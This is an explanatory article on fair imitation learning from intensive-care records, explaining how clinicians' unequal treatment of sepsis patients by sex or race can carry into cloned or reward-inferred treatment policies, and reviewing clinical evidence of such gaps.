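# Fair imitation learning from clinical demonstrations: keeping prejudice out of learned treatment policies

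## Learning treatment decisions by copying clinicians

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded decisions. In medicine, the program learns from hospital data and produces a treatment policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient in a particular condition. Fair imitation learning also requires that the policy not treat people differently by sex, ethnicity or a similar characteristic without a medical reason. Much of the work uses intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

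A hypothetical seventy-year-old woman is spending her first night in intensive care with sepsis. Her record follows a real format, with a new row every four hours until she leaves the unit or dies. One row might list a mean blood pressure of 58 mmHg, a heart rate of 115, a lactate level of 3.9 mmol/L, and some forty other vital signs and laboratory values. The row also lists the two treatments that sepsis researchers usually study. In this case, her doctors gave 600 mL of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

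Each row of measurements is a *state*, s, and each pair of doses is an *action*, a. The sequence of states and actions over her whole stay, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, is one *trajectory*. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. The doctors also follow a policy, though an unwritten one. A *reward* R(s, a) is a number that scores a step. For example, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses a reward of 100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

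Treatment decisions can be modeled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward, the probabilities T(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, a number just under 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when a patient's care follows it, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This isn't strictly true for patients, since a blood pressure of 58 means something different when it is falling than when it is rising. Researchers compensate by adding recent changes to the state or, as Sun and Tang do, by having a neural network compress the patient's history into it.

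### The usual sepsis data

Sepsis researchers were using rows that each covered four hours in 2017, but the format caught on after 2018. That year, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program to choose fluid and vasopressor doses. Most later sepsis work follows their design. The patients come from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, and meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires an infection and a rise of two or more points in the SOFA score.

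SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain, kidneys) from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades, so a higher score means worse organ failure. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, though it can also rise for other reasons. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) classes a patient as in septic shock when blood pressure stays low despite at least two litres of fluid in twelve hours, the patient needs vasopressors, and lactate is above 2 mmol/L.

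*Fair Policy Learning* (Liu, 2021), a Cambridge dissertation, is one of the few works to combine imitation learning, fairness and sepsis. Its cohort has 19,585 patients, of whom 10,901 were men and 1,873 died. Each patient has about thirteen rows of data on average, and each row has 46 features: gender, age, weight, and 43 vital signs, laboratory values and other clinical measurements. The features do not include ethnicity, so a policy trained on them cannot use it directly, but researchers would have to go back to the database to check the policy for ethnic differences.

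Other versions of the cohort differ somewhat in features, follow-up time and size. Sun and Tang use 38 features and follow patients for up to eighty hours. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 19,418 patients over 72 hours, and Huang and colleagues built a larger cohort of 35,239 from MIMIC-IV, the newer release of the database. Two papers on MIMIC sepsis patients may therefore have trained on noticeably different groups of people.

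The actions are coarser than the doses. Fluid and vasopressor each fall into five levels, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. Some teams cut the levels at percentiles of the doses in the data. Sun and Tang use fixed clinical boundaries, which for a four-hour window come to these:

| Level | Fluid in four hours | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
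| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

The woman's 600 mL and 0.1 micrograms put her at level 2 on both, and 950 mL would have put her at the same level as 600 mL. If clinicians habitually gave one group 550 mL and another group 950 mL, both groups would have the same action labels, so a program that learned from the labels could neither copy the difference nor correct it.

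The four-hour window also loses information. A drop in blood pressure and the vasopressor given to treat it can fall in the same window, which hides their order. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, argue that such windows smooth irregular care into an unrealistic record, on which a harmful policy can look good. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours, keeping everything else the same. The one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall when training used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour, but the pattern changed under another training method. The conventional four-hour window is therefore probably not the best choice.

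Survival is a blunt reward, because one number at the end has to account for thirteen or so decisions. Liu therefore also scores each step, with a formula from earlier sepsis research:

outcome = −0.025 · [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the woman's SOFA score goes from 8 to 9 while her lactate goes from 3.9 to 4.4. The step scores −0.125 − 0.92, or about −1.05. The half-unit rise in lactate lowers the score about seven times as much as the full point of organ failure. These weights are a design choice that a clinician could reasonably dispute.

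### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to copy the doctors is behavioural cloning. It ignores the order of events, treats every pair of state and action as a separate example, and trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over the N recorded pairs, where θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters. If the clone gave a probability of 0.5 to the doses that the woman's doctors chose, her row adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave them 0.05, the row adds 3.0. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when π_θ(a|s) equals the share of cases in which clinicians took action a in state s. The clone then reproduces the clinicians' habits at the rate at which they occurred, prejudiced habits included.

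Sources differ on whether cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this as a premise, while *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) lists no assumption about the expert's policy. Hüyük and colleagues are right about the fitting, since the arithmetic works for any demonstrator, however bad. Optimality matters if the clone will be used to treat patients, but not if the goal is to describe what clinicians do. Hüyük and colleagues use their own, more readable kind of imitation for such descriptions, applying it to decisions about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

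The demonstrations also come from many clinicians, so a policy cloned from the pooled record blends their styles and may not match any single doctor's practice. Ejilemele (2025), in *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data*, drops the single-expert assumption and trains a model to separate several treatment styles in MIMIC. The model predicted the next action better than the methods it was compared with, but MIMIC has no ground-truth styles against which to check the separation.

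### Inferring what the clinicians wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what the doctors were trying to achieve. The program proposes a reward, works out the policy that would maximise it, compares that policy with the recorded behaviour, adjusts the reward, and repeats. Infinitely many rewards fit any set of demonstrations, so each method needs an extra rule for choosing among them. For example, a reward that is the same for every action fits any demonstrations, because under it no action could be a mistake. The maximum-entropy version assumes that a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with the reward it collects, and otherwise assumes as little as possible. This allows for experts who are good but not perfect.

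Adversarial imitation mostly does without an explicit reward. It trains a policy alongside a classifier that tries to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the expert's, until the classifier no longer can. The policy has to match both the expert's choices and the mix of situations those choices lead to, which cloning ignores.

Inverse and adversarial methods normally need live practice. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) point out in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* that these algorithms repeatedly run the half-trained policy to find out which states it reaches. This is harmless in a video game, but in a hospital it would mean treating patients with an unfinished policy, and no simulator of a septic patient is good enough to use instead. Clinical researchers therefore have to work from logged data, which the field calls the offline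 setting. They can adapt inverse or adversarial methods by estimating from the log what a new policy would have led to, but those estimates are noisy and the methods need them at every round. Jarrett and colleagues instead keep the cloning loss and add a second term, which reuses the classifier's raw scores as a model of how common each state is.

### How small errors compound

Much of cloning's appeal here is that it is offline from the start, but its errors are known to compound. Suppose the clone withholds the vasopressor at a step where the doctors would have given it. The woman's blood pressure drops further than it would have, leaving her in a state that the doctors' patients seldom reached. The clone has few examples of that state to learn from, so it is more likely to make a second error, which leads to a state even less like those in the data.

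Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as follows. Let ε be the clone's error rate on states that the expert visits, let T be the number of decisions (the horizon), and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

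J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with a chance of roughly ε each time, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. With ε at 0.01 and thirteen decisions, the extra loss is at most 1.7 out of a possible 13. With hourly decisions over eighty hours, it could be as high as 64 out of 80 if the error rate stayed the same. The bound is tight, since on some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

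Ross and colleagues also propose a solution, DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached, and the algorithm adds those answers to the training data. This works for racing games, but for sepsis the learner's treatment decisions would first have to put real patients into those states.

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that when cloning uses the log loss above, its error need grow only linearly with the horizon if the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step. They also show that if the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, error that grows with the square of the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. Clinicians seem to be this kind of expert, since two doctors, or the same doctor on different nights, can choose different doses for the same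 recorded state.

The main guarantees also assume that the model can represent the expert's policy, which is doubtful when doctors react to things at the bedside that are never recorded in the database. Experiments on simulated control tasks in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this kind of mismatch, more than a shortage of data, is the likely cause of compounding errors.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves a more pessimistic result for experts whose actions contain noise. In the worst case, the difficulty of recovering the noise-free expert from logged data alone grows exponentially with the horizon, whatever the method. Fair imitation also aims to learn a cleaner policy than the recorded one, but it is unclear how far the theorem applies, since prejudice is a pattern and may be easier to remove than noise.

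Nobody can tell from a clinical log how badly a particular clone would drift. Testing the clone on held-out patients doesn't help much, because doctors' decisions produced every state in the test set.

### The clinician or the reward as the standard

Cloning is still used. Frost and Harris cloned decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. They placed a decision at every blood-glucose measurement, when a clinician would think about the dose, instead of using fixed time windows. This gave 376,310 decisions. The clone scored 0.94 at recognising when clinicians stopped the infusion and 0.82 at recognising when they left it unchanged, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Its doses differed from the clinicians' by 0.61 units per hour on average.

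A harder case is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, had records of 78 children from one Dallas hospital, but the records did not include the clinicians' actions. The team inferred them from changes in the children's arterial oxygen pressure. If it rose by more than 25 mmHg within an hour, they labelled that hour "increase". Oxygen can also rise because the child is getting better, in which case the clone learns from a recovery as if it were a clinician's decision. A follow-up by an overlapping team, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, instead used variables that clinicians control directly, such as the machine's oxygen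 flow.

The follow-up also compares imitation learning with its main rival, offline reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of log. In imitation learning, the right action is the one the clinicians would have taken. Offline reinforcement learning instead looks for the action that brings the most reward, using the clinicians' choices only as evidence about what each action leads to. Someone therefore has to specify the reward. In the ECMO study, doctors set target ranges for blood pressure, lactate and other measurements, and the team added penalties for neurological injury.

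On the same 78 children, the imitation policy disagreed with the clinicians in 6% of decisions and had an estimated value of −4.32. Unrestricted reinforcement learning reached −0.18 but disagreed in 68%. The disagreement rates are less informative than they look, because in most hours nobody changes a given setting, and a policy that never changed one would also agree with the clinicians most of the time. The values are also less informative than they look, because they are estimated from the log using the reward that only the reinforcement learning policy was trained to maximise. That policy also departs from the clinicians in about two-thirds of decisions, so most of the log offers little direct evidence about its choices. The team states that neither the estimated value nor the agreement establishes a benefit to patients, and that policies learned from such records by either method may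 carry over biases in past practice.

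## How biased treatment passes into a learned policy

Suppose that, among equally ill sepsis patients, clinicians give a vasopressor to 60% of men and 40% of women, with no medical reason for the difference. Men make up 70% of the patients. A program that learns from these decisions can pick up the difference in several ways, most of which remain possible even if the patients' sex is deleted from the data.

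### Direct use of the attribute

In the simplest case, the policy takes the sensitive attribute as an input. If sex is part of the state, as it is in Liu's sepsis cohort, a behavioural clone learns different treatment rates for men and women. It gives a man a 60% chance of the vasopressor and a woman a 40% chance, which is correct by the standard of imitation.

Clinical scores written by hand can use race just as directly. The Lown Institute's *Bias in clinical algorithms make health disparities worse* describes a heart failure score from the American Heart Association that, for unclear reasons, ranks Black patients as less likely to die in hospital than other patients. Doctors who rely on the score may give Black patients less care. A program that copied those doctors would learn the effect of the score even if the score wasn't in its data.

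A policy in use usually has to recommend a single action, and the natural choice is the most likely one. Under this *greedy* rule, the clone recommends the vasopressor for all men (60% probability) and no women (40%). The 20-percentage-point gap in the records becomes a 100-point gap in the recommendations, even though the clone's probabilities were exactly right.

The greedy rule can also erase a gap. If clinicians had treated 90% of men and 70% of women, the clone would have recommended treatment for everybody. But with the usual 25 dose combinations, the most likely action may have a probability far below half, so a tiny difference in clinicians' habits can decide the recommendation. If clinicians gave one dose to 12% of men and 11% of women, a neighbouring dose to 11% of men and 12% of women, and every other dose less often, a greedy clone would give all the men the first dose and all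 the women the second.

### Deleting the attribute

Removing sex from the inputs achieves *fairness through unawareness*. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (Liu, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a ban on explicitly using the sensitive attribute in a prediction. For a policy, this means π(a|x, z) = π(a|x), where z is the sensitive attribute and x is everything else in the record.

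The ban does not cover proxies, which are recorded variables that partly reveal the attribute. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods and can exclude a racial group without asking anyone's race. Intensive-care records contain many proxies for sex. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) builds a sepsis cohort from MIMIC-IV whose features include height, weight, haemoglobin and creatinine, all of which differ on average between men and women.

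When a clone has no access to z, it learns the average of the groups' treatment rates, weighted by how likely each group is given the rest of the record:

P(a|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) P(a|x, z)

In the example this comes to 0.6 − 0.2p, where p is the probability that the patient is a woman given x. If x is unrelated to sex, p is 0.3 for everyone, and every patient has a 54% chance of getting the vasopressor. A patient whose other data indicate a 90% probability of being a woman has a chance of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%. For a patient with a 10% probability of being a woman, the chance is 58%. The clone can learn this difference without working out anyone's sex, because it only has to find that clinicians treated patients with such data less often.

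To see the effect on whole groups, suppose that every patient has one of these two profiles. A quarter of patients must then have the 90% profile, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. That quarter includes three-quarters of the women and about 4% of the men. The treatment rates, rounded, are as follows:

| Policy | Men treated | Women treated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, or a clone that has sex as an input | 60% | 40% | 20 |
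| The same clone, greedy | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Clone without sex, no proxies | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| The same clone, greedy | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Clone without sex, two profiles | 57% | 46% | 11 |
| The same clone, greedy | 96% | 25% | 71 |

A hospital that removed patients' sex from the data and then always chose the policy's most likely action could therefore end up with a treatment gap more than three times as large as its clinicians' own.

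Deleting sex from the records guarantees that two patients whose remaining records are identical get the same recommendation, even if their sexes differ. If the policy keeps the clone's probabilities, deletion also narrows the average gap to the extent that the remaining data conceal sex. Equally ill men and women may still get different treatment, because their remaining records usually differ. Deletion also doesn't ensure that the level of treatment is right. The 54% depends on the patient mix, and the same habits would give 46% if women made up 70% of the patients.

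In *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare*, a review of 103 articles, Chen and Marrero (2024) warn that ignoring a sensitive attribute may leave inequity in place when other variables correlate with it. They also note that haemoglobin A1c, a standard marker of diabetes, varies with sex and ethnicity, so conclusions drawn from the pooled population can be wrong for particular groups.

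### Measurements that are wrong for one group

Biased treatment can also enter through the state, even when no clinician is prejudiced. A pulse oximeter estimates a patient's blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. According to *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, pulse oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black people, because dark skin responds differently to the light.

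Suppose two patients have a blood oxygen reading of 94%, but their true levels are 94% and 87%. Doctors who trust the reading give both patients the same amount of oxygen, which is too little for the second. A policy cloned from these decisions learns that this amount is right for anyone with that reading. Race played no part in the decisions, so deleting it from the data changes nothing. Comparing patients with equal recorded states wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the error is in the recorded state.

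Keeping race in the data could help here. The MIMIC-IV features that Jeong and colleagues use include oxygen saturation from both arterial blood samples and the oximeter. From patients who have both measurements, a model could learn how much the two differ in each racial group.

Missing measurements can have a similar effect. Jeong and colleagues fill gaps in the usual ways, by carrying the last value forward or interpolating, and by using the feature's average for the time before a patient's first measurement. But if doctors order a lactate test later for one group, those patients' records show an average lactate until the test, however ill they are, and the program learns from data that understate their illness. Staff may also record less pain than a patient feels, and a clone would then match its pain relief to the recorded score.

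### Reasons missing from the record

Doctors also act on things that they notice at the bedside and never enter in the database. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what imitation does in such cases, using games and simulated navigation. If the learner can represent any policy based on what it observes, then

π_clone(o) = E[π_expert(S) | f(S) = o],

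where S is the full state, f(S) is the part of it that the learner observes, and o is a particular observation. In words, the clone averages the expert's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. The mixture formula above is the special case in which the patient's sex is the hidden part.

Such an average can be a policy that no expert would follow. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, three of four doors are unlocked. One of these three hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The fourth door hides a reward of 1 but needs a code. The expert knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. An imitator without that knowledge learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, which loses two-thirds of a point on average. It never learns to look for the code, because the expert never needed it.

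Doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions also make prejudice harder to identify. Suppose the doctors at a second hospital have no prejudice. They withhold the vasopressor from every patient with a certain unrecorded bedside sign, which occurs in 40% of the men and 60% of the women, and give it to everyone else. This hospital's records also show treatment rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, so a clone learns the same policy as in the first hospital, and no algorithm can distinguish the two hospitals using these records alone. Raising the women's rate would correct an injustice in the first hospital, but in the second it would give the drug to women whose doctors had good reason to withhold it.

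### Undertreatment that changes later states

An early decision also affects the patient's later states. Suppose 30% of untreated patients and 10% of treated patients go into shock within four hours. At the clinicians' treatment rates, 18% of the men and 22% of the women go into shock.

If the doctors then treat everyone in shock alike, a comparison of patients in shock shows no difference in treatment, even though the earlier decisions caused some of the women to go into shock. A clone that keeps the clinicians' probabilities reproduces the 18% and 22%, while a greedy clone with sex as an input produces 10% and 30%. This harm is separate from the compounding errors of imitation, because a clone can pass it on even when it copies every decision accurately.

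The state also becomes a weak proxy for sex. Women make up 30% of all patients in the example but 34% of those in shock. A policy that gave patients in shock less of some scarce treatment would therefore slightly disadvantage women, even if sex were deleted from the data.

### Rewards inferred from biased decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning might seem to avoid the problem, since it looks for the clinicians' goals instead of copying their actions. The formula that Jarrett and colleagues give for it shows why it doesn't. The method chooses the reward R that minimises

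ψ(R) + max_π [V_R(π) + H(π)] − V_R(π_clinicians).

Here V_R(π) is the value of policy π under reward R, H(π) measures how random the policy is, and ψ(R) is a term that favours some kinds of reward over others. Leaving ψ aside, the formula measures how far the clinicians fall short of the best policy. The method therefore searches for a reward that makes the clinicians' behaviour look as close to optimal as possible. If the clinicians undertreated women, the best-fitting reward gives less value to treating women.

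For a single decision where ψ has no effect, the reward for treating minus the reward for not treating equals the log odds of treatment, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 for men and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for women. Under the inferred reward, the vasopressor is a benefit to men and an equally large harm to women. A program that maximises this reward will treat every man and no woman, as the greedy clone did.

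Leaving sex out of the reward brings back the mixture. The patient who is 90% likely to be a woman gets −0.32, and the one who is 10% likely to be a woman gets +0.32. If the reward can depend on body weight, a penalty for treating lighter patients could account for part of the gap, and a reviewer might mistake that penalty for a medical judgement.

Researchers can instead write the reward, for example by scoring survival, but then doctors' hidden reasons for treatment cause a different error. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that reinforcement learning was biased against aggressive treatment because the level of treatment patients received was correlated with their risk of death. This could especially hurt an undertreated group. If doctors gave women the vasopressor only when they were desperately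 ill, and the record didn't capture how ill they were, treated women would die often and the drug would appear dangerous for women.

### Evidence from trained models

The best-known example of a model learning unequal care is a prediction tool. *Promoting racial equity in digital health* describes a 2019 study of a widely used commercial algorithm that gave sicker Black patients the same risk level as healthier White patients. The algorithm used health costs as a stand-in for health needs, but less money is spent on the care of Black patients than of White patients with the same needs.

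Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives some reasons why spending can understate need. Poorer patients use medical services less even when they have insurance, and Black patients who face bias get worse care and trust their doctors less. The algorithm could predict spending accurately and still underestimate need, just as a policy cloned from clinicians' decisions can predict treatment accurately and still recommend too little. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy news outlet, raises the same concern about tools that predict sepsis, because the records used to build them reflect unequal care.

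There is less evidence on learned treatment policies. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) reports that a policy with access to sensitive attributes, trained on data from the PowerED programme for opioid misuse, tended to give more treatment to male, non-Hispanic, younger and more educated patients. That policy maximised a reward, so its unequal recommendations may not have been copied from past decisions.

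Smith (2023), in *Insights into the Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, trained policies for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, on particular patient populations to show how the choice of data can bias a policy. The review *Bias in Reinforcement Learning* warns that policies trained carelessly on hospital records can pass on existing bias. Jeong and colleagues use this tendency when they train a policy on one group of sepsis patients and apply it to another, which is informative only if the policy reproduces how doctors treated the first group.

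Chen and Marrero's survey states that reinforcement learning policies often offer Black veterans fewer chances of cardiovascular screening than White veterans, but it gives no citation for this claim. Two related studies of veterans don't support it. *The use of percutaneous coronary intervention in black and white veterans* found that Black veterans with heart attacks were less likely to undergo a procedure that opens blocked arteries, but clinicians made those decisions. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* found that a risk score used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs underestimates Black veterans' risk of death, but the score doesn't choose treatments. Without a primary study, the survey's claim shouldn't count as evidence about learned policies.

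Models trained on unequal care don't always cause harm. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* tested models that screen for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. Black patients in the United States account for a disproportionate share of missed and delayed diagnoses of this disease, and in the study's cohort it was about five times as common among them as among other racial groups. The study still found a low risk of harm from algorithmic bias if its health system adopted any of the models.

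### Bias that the algorithm adds

Comparing a policy's gap with the clinicians' gap on the same patients helps separate inherited bias from added bias. In the vasopressor example, the greedy clone's gap is 100 points, of which 20 came from the clinicians and 80 from the greedy rule.

Training can also add bias when a group is small. The training loss averages over all recorded decisions, so a group that supplies 3% of the decisions gets 3% of the weight. A model that can't fit everyone well will achieve a lower loss by fitting the other 97%. The resulting errors may go in any direction, including towards too much treatment. Chen and Marrero's survey gives the example of models for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, which do well for European patients and poorly for Asian patients. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* also distinguishes groups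 that are scarce in the training data from groups that face discrimination in care. The distinction affects the remedy, because more records from a small group should improve the fit, but more records from the same prejudiced clinicians would only make the clone copy their habits more exactly.

Poor fit can be hard to correct, as it was with the veterans' risk score. The University of Pennsylvania team found that Black and White veterans had equivalent scores after additional matching on age. They attribute the unfairness mainly to Black veterans' younger age and to racial differences in the relationship between disease and death. Reweighting the data, adding interaction terms and fitting separate models by race all failed to remove the racial difference in how often the score missed high-risk patients. The team concluded that a fair score probably needs more detailed data on patients' social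 circumstances.

Past exclusion also leaves gaps in what a program can learn. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, use the example of a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. The bank therefore knows least about the groups it has excluded most, and its uncertainty can become a reason to keep excluding them. In simulations, Lee and colleagues improved fairness measures without a loss to the lender by taking more chances on applicants the model was uncertain about.

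The same problem exists in intensive care. If doctors seldom gave women an early vasopressor, the log has few examples of how women respond, and a program that avoids poorly documented actions will keep withholding the drug. Lee and colleagues' solution of taking more chances is hard to apply here because it would mean experimenting on patients.

The training objective can also widen a gap between groups. In *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2025) simulated ten years of treatment for high blood pressure in three groups of patients, clustered by health risk. The healthiest group consisted mainly of younger White women, and the most vulnerable group was older and included many Black men. Under clinical guidelines, the healthiest group averaged 5.41 quality-adjusted life years and the most vulnerable 3.83. A policy trained only to maximise this measure raised the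 averages to 9.74 and 5.11.

All three groups did better than under the guidelines, but the average difference between groups rose from 1.05 to 3.09. The program had no prejudiced decisions to copy, so the wider gap came from the objective and from how much treatment could help each group in the simulation. Anyone who compared the two policies by the gap alone would choose the guidelines, even though they were worse for every group.

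## Checking clinical records for unequal treatment

Imitation learning trains a policy on clinicians' decisions, so a research team should check those decisions for bias first. A difference in treatment rates between groups is *warranted* if medical reasons or the patients' wishes explain it, and *unwarranted* otherwise, so a gap alone doesn't show bias. The team can use clinical research to judge which treatments to examine closely and how large a gap to expect.

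### Pain treatment and beliefs about race

Experiments provide the cleanest evidence, because a researcher can invent two patients who differ only in race. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) gave 222 white American medical students and residents two written cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, and the team varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. Hoffman and colleagues counted a narcotic as the accurate choice because, for each case, at least eight of ten experienced physicians said they would prescribe one.

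The participants also judged statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven of these were false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the participants thought at least one of the eleven was possibly, probably or definitely true. Those who held more of these false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and they recommended accurate treatment 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Those who held fewer rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no significant difference in treatment accuracy.

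Across all participants, neither pain ratings nor treatment differed significantly by race. Comparing averages would therefore have missed the bias, and an audit of hospital records could miss it too if it doesn't distinguish one clinician's decisions from another's.

These recommendations were for imaginary patients, but Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study of real emergency-room patients with broken limbs. In that study, 57% of Black patients and 74% of white patients received painkillers, although the two groups reported similar pain.

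The direction of a gap can also depend on which treatment researchers count. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* describes an American study, presented in 2024, of pain treatment after surgery. Black patients were 74% more likely than white patients to get opioids alone and less likely to get a combination of painkillers, which tends to control pain better. Researchers who counted only the opioid-only prescriptions could have concluded that Black patients were getting more pain relief.

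### Life support and sex

For intensive care, the evidence comes from records instead of experiments, and the largest recent studies concern sex. Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes*, analysed 303,875 patients in the Swedish intensive-care registry. Of the men, 36.1% were ventilated through a breathing tube, compared with 31.4% of the women. After adjustment for age and severity of illness at admission, women's odds of ventilation were 0.86 times men's, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If men's rate is 36.1%, this puts the rate for comparable women at about 32.7%, so adjustment shrinks the gap from 4.7 percentage points to about 3.4. For continuous dialysis, the odds ratio was 0.82.

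The results differed for the 40,180 patients with sepsis. Their odds ratio for ventilation was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.01), which is consistent with no difference, but the dialysis gap remained, with an odds ratio of 0.89. Among patients with acute brain injury, women were slightly more likely than men to be on a ventilator. A team that wants to clone sepsis treatment therefore can't rely on a figure for intensive care in general.

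*Sex differences in temporary mechanical circulatory support, vascular complications, and mortality* used US data from 2016 to 2023 to compare women and men whose hearts were failing after a heart attack. Women's adjusted odds of getting a mechanical pump or similar support were 0.77 times men's. Women were also more likely to die.

Less treatment isn't always worse treatment, though. *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* cites an Austrian study in which women arrived sicker than men, received fewer invasive treatments and survived about as often. The men may have had treatment they didn't need, in which case a policy that raised women's rate to match would give women unnecessary treatment too.

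Patients may also refuse treatment. Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit*, studied decisions to withhold or withdraw life support among 111,354 Swedish patients. After adjustment for age and severity, women's odds of having life support limited were 1.21 times men's. These decisions also came earlier for women, at a median of 2.8 hours after admission compared with 4.5 hours for men.

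The registry is unusual in having a field for the doctors' reasons. When limitations began in intensive care, doctors cited the patient's autonomy for 7.8% of the women and 5.9% of the men. This difference can account for only part of the gap. Women were also more likely to arrive with a limitation already in place, and the registry doesn't have full details of those decisions.

### Sepsis care by sex and race

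O'Brien and Schrock (2025), in *Sepsis Presentation, Interventions, and Outcome Differences Among Men and Women*, compared more than 900,000 emergency patients with sepsis from 119 healthcare organisations. They matched women to men with similar age, race, medical history and source of infection. In the matched groups, 16.5% of women and 17.6% of men received a vasopressor within a day, an odds ratio of 0.92. The women were slightly less likely to die.

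The gap is small, and some of it may be warranted, since the women had lower lactate on arrival. O'Brien and Schrock couldn't match patients on sepsis severity because the database provides only group totals. Mortality data don't show whether the gap is warranted either. In the Swedish registry, women with sepsis had higher odds of death than men of the same age and severity.

The recent studies of MIMIC-IV don't show a simple pattern of undertreatment by race. *Potential source of bias in AI models* covers 15,601 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Non-White patients received a median of 2,060 mL of fluid on their first day, and White patients received 1,690 mL. The two groups had equal median SOFA scores, but the non-White patients had slightly higher lactate, which could justify more fluid. The database also omits fluid that patients received before they reached intensive care. The extra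 fluid may therefore have made up for less treatment in the emergency room, or added to equal treatment there.

*Potential source of bias in AI models* mainly examined whether doctors measured lactate at all. In its preprint, Black patients had 1.19 times the adjusted odds of having lactate measured on the first day. A patient's recorded state may therefore be more accurate for one group than for another.

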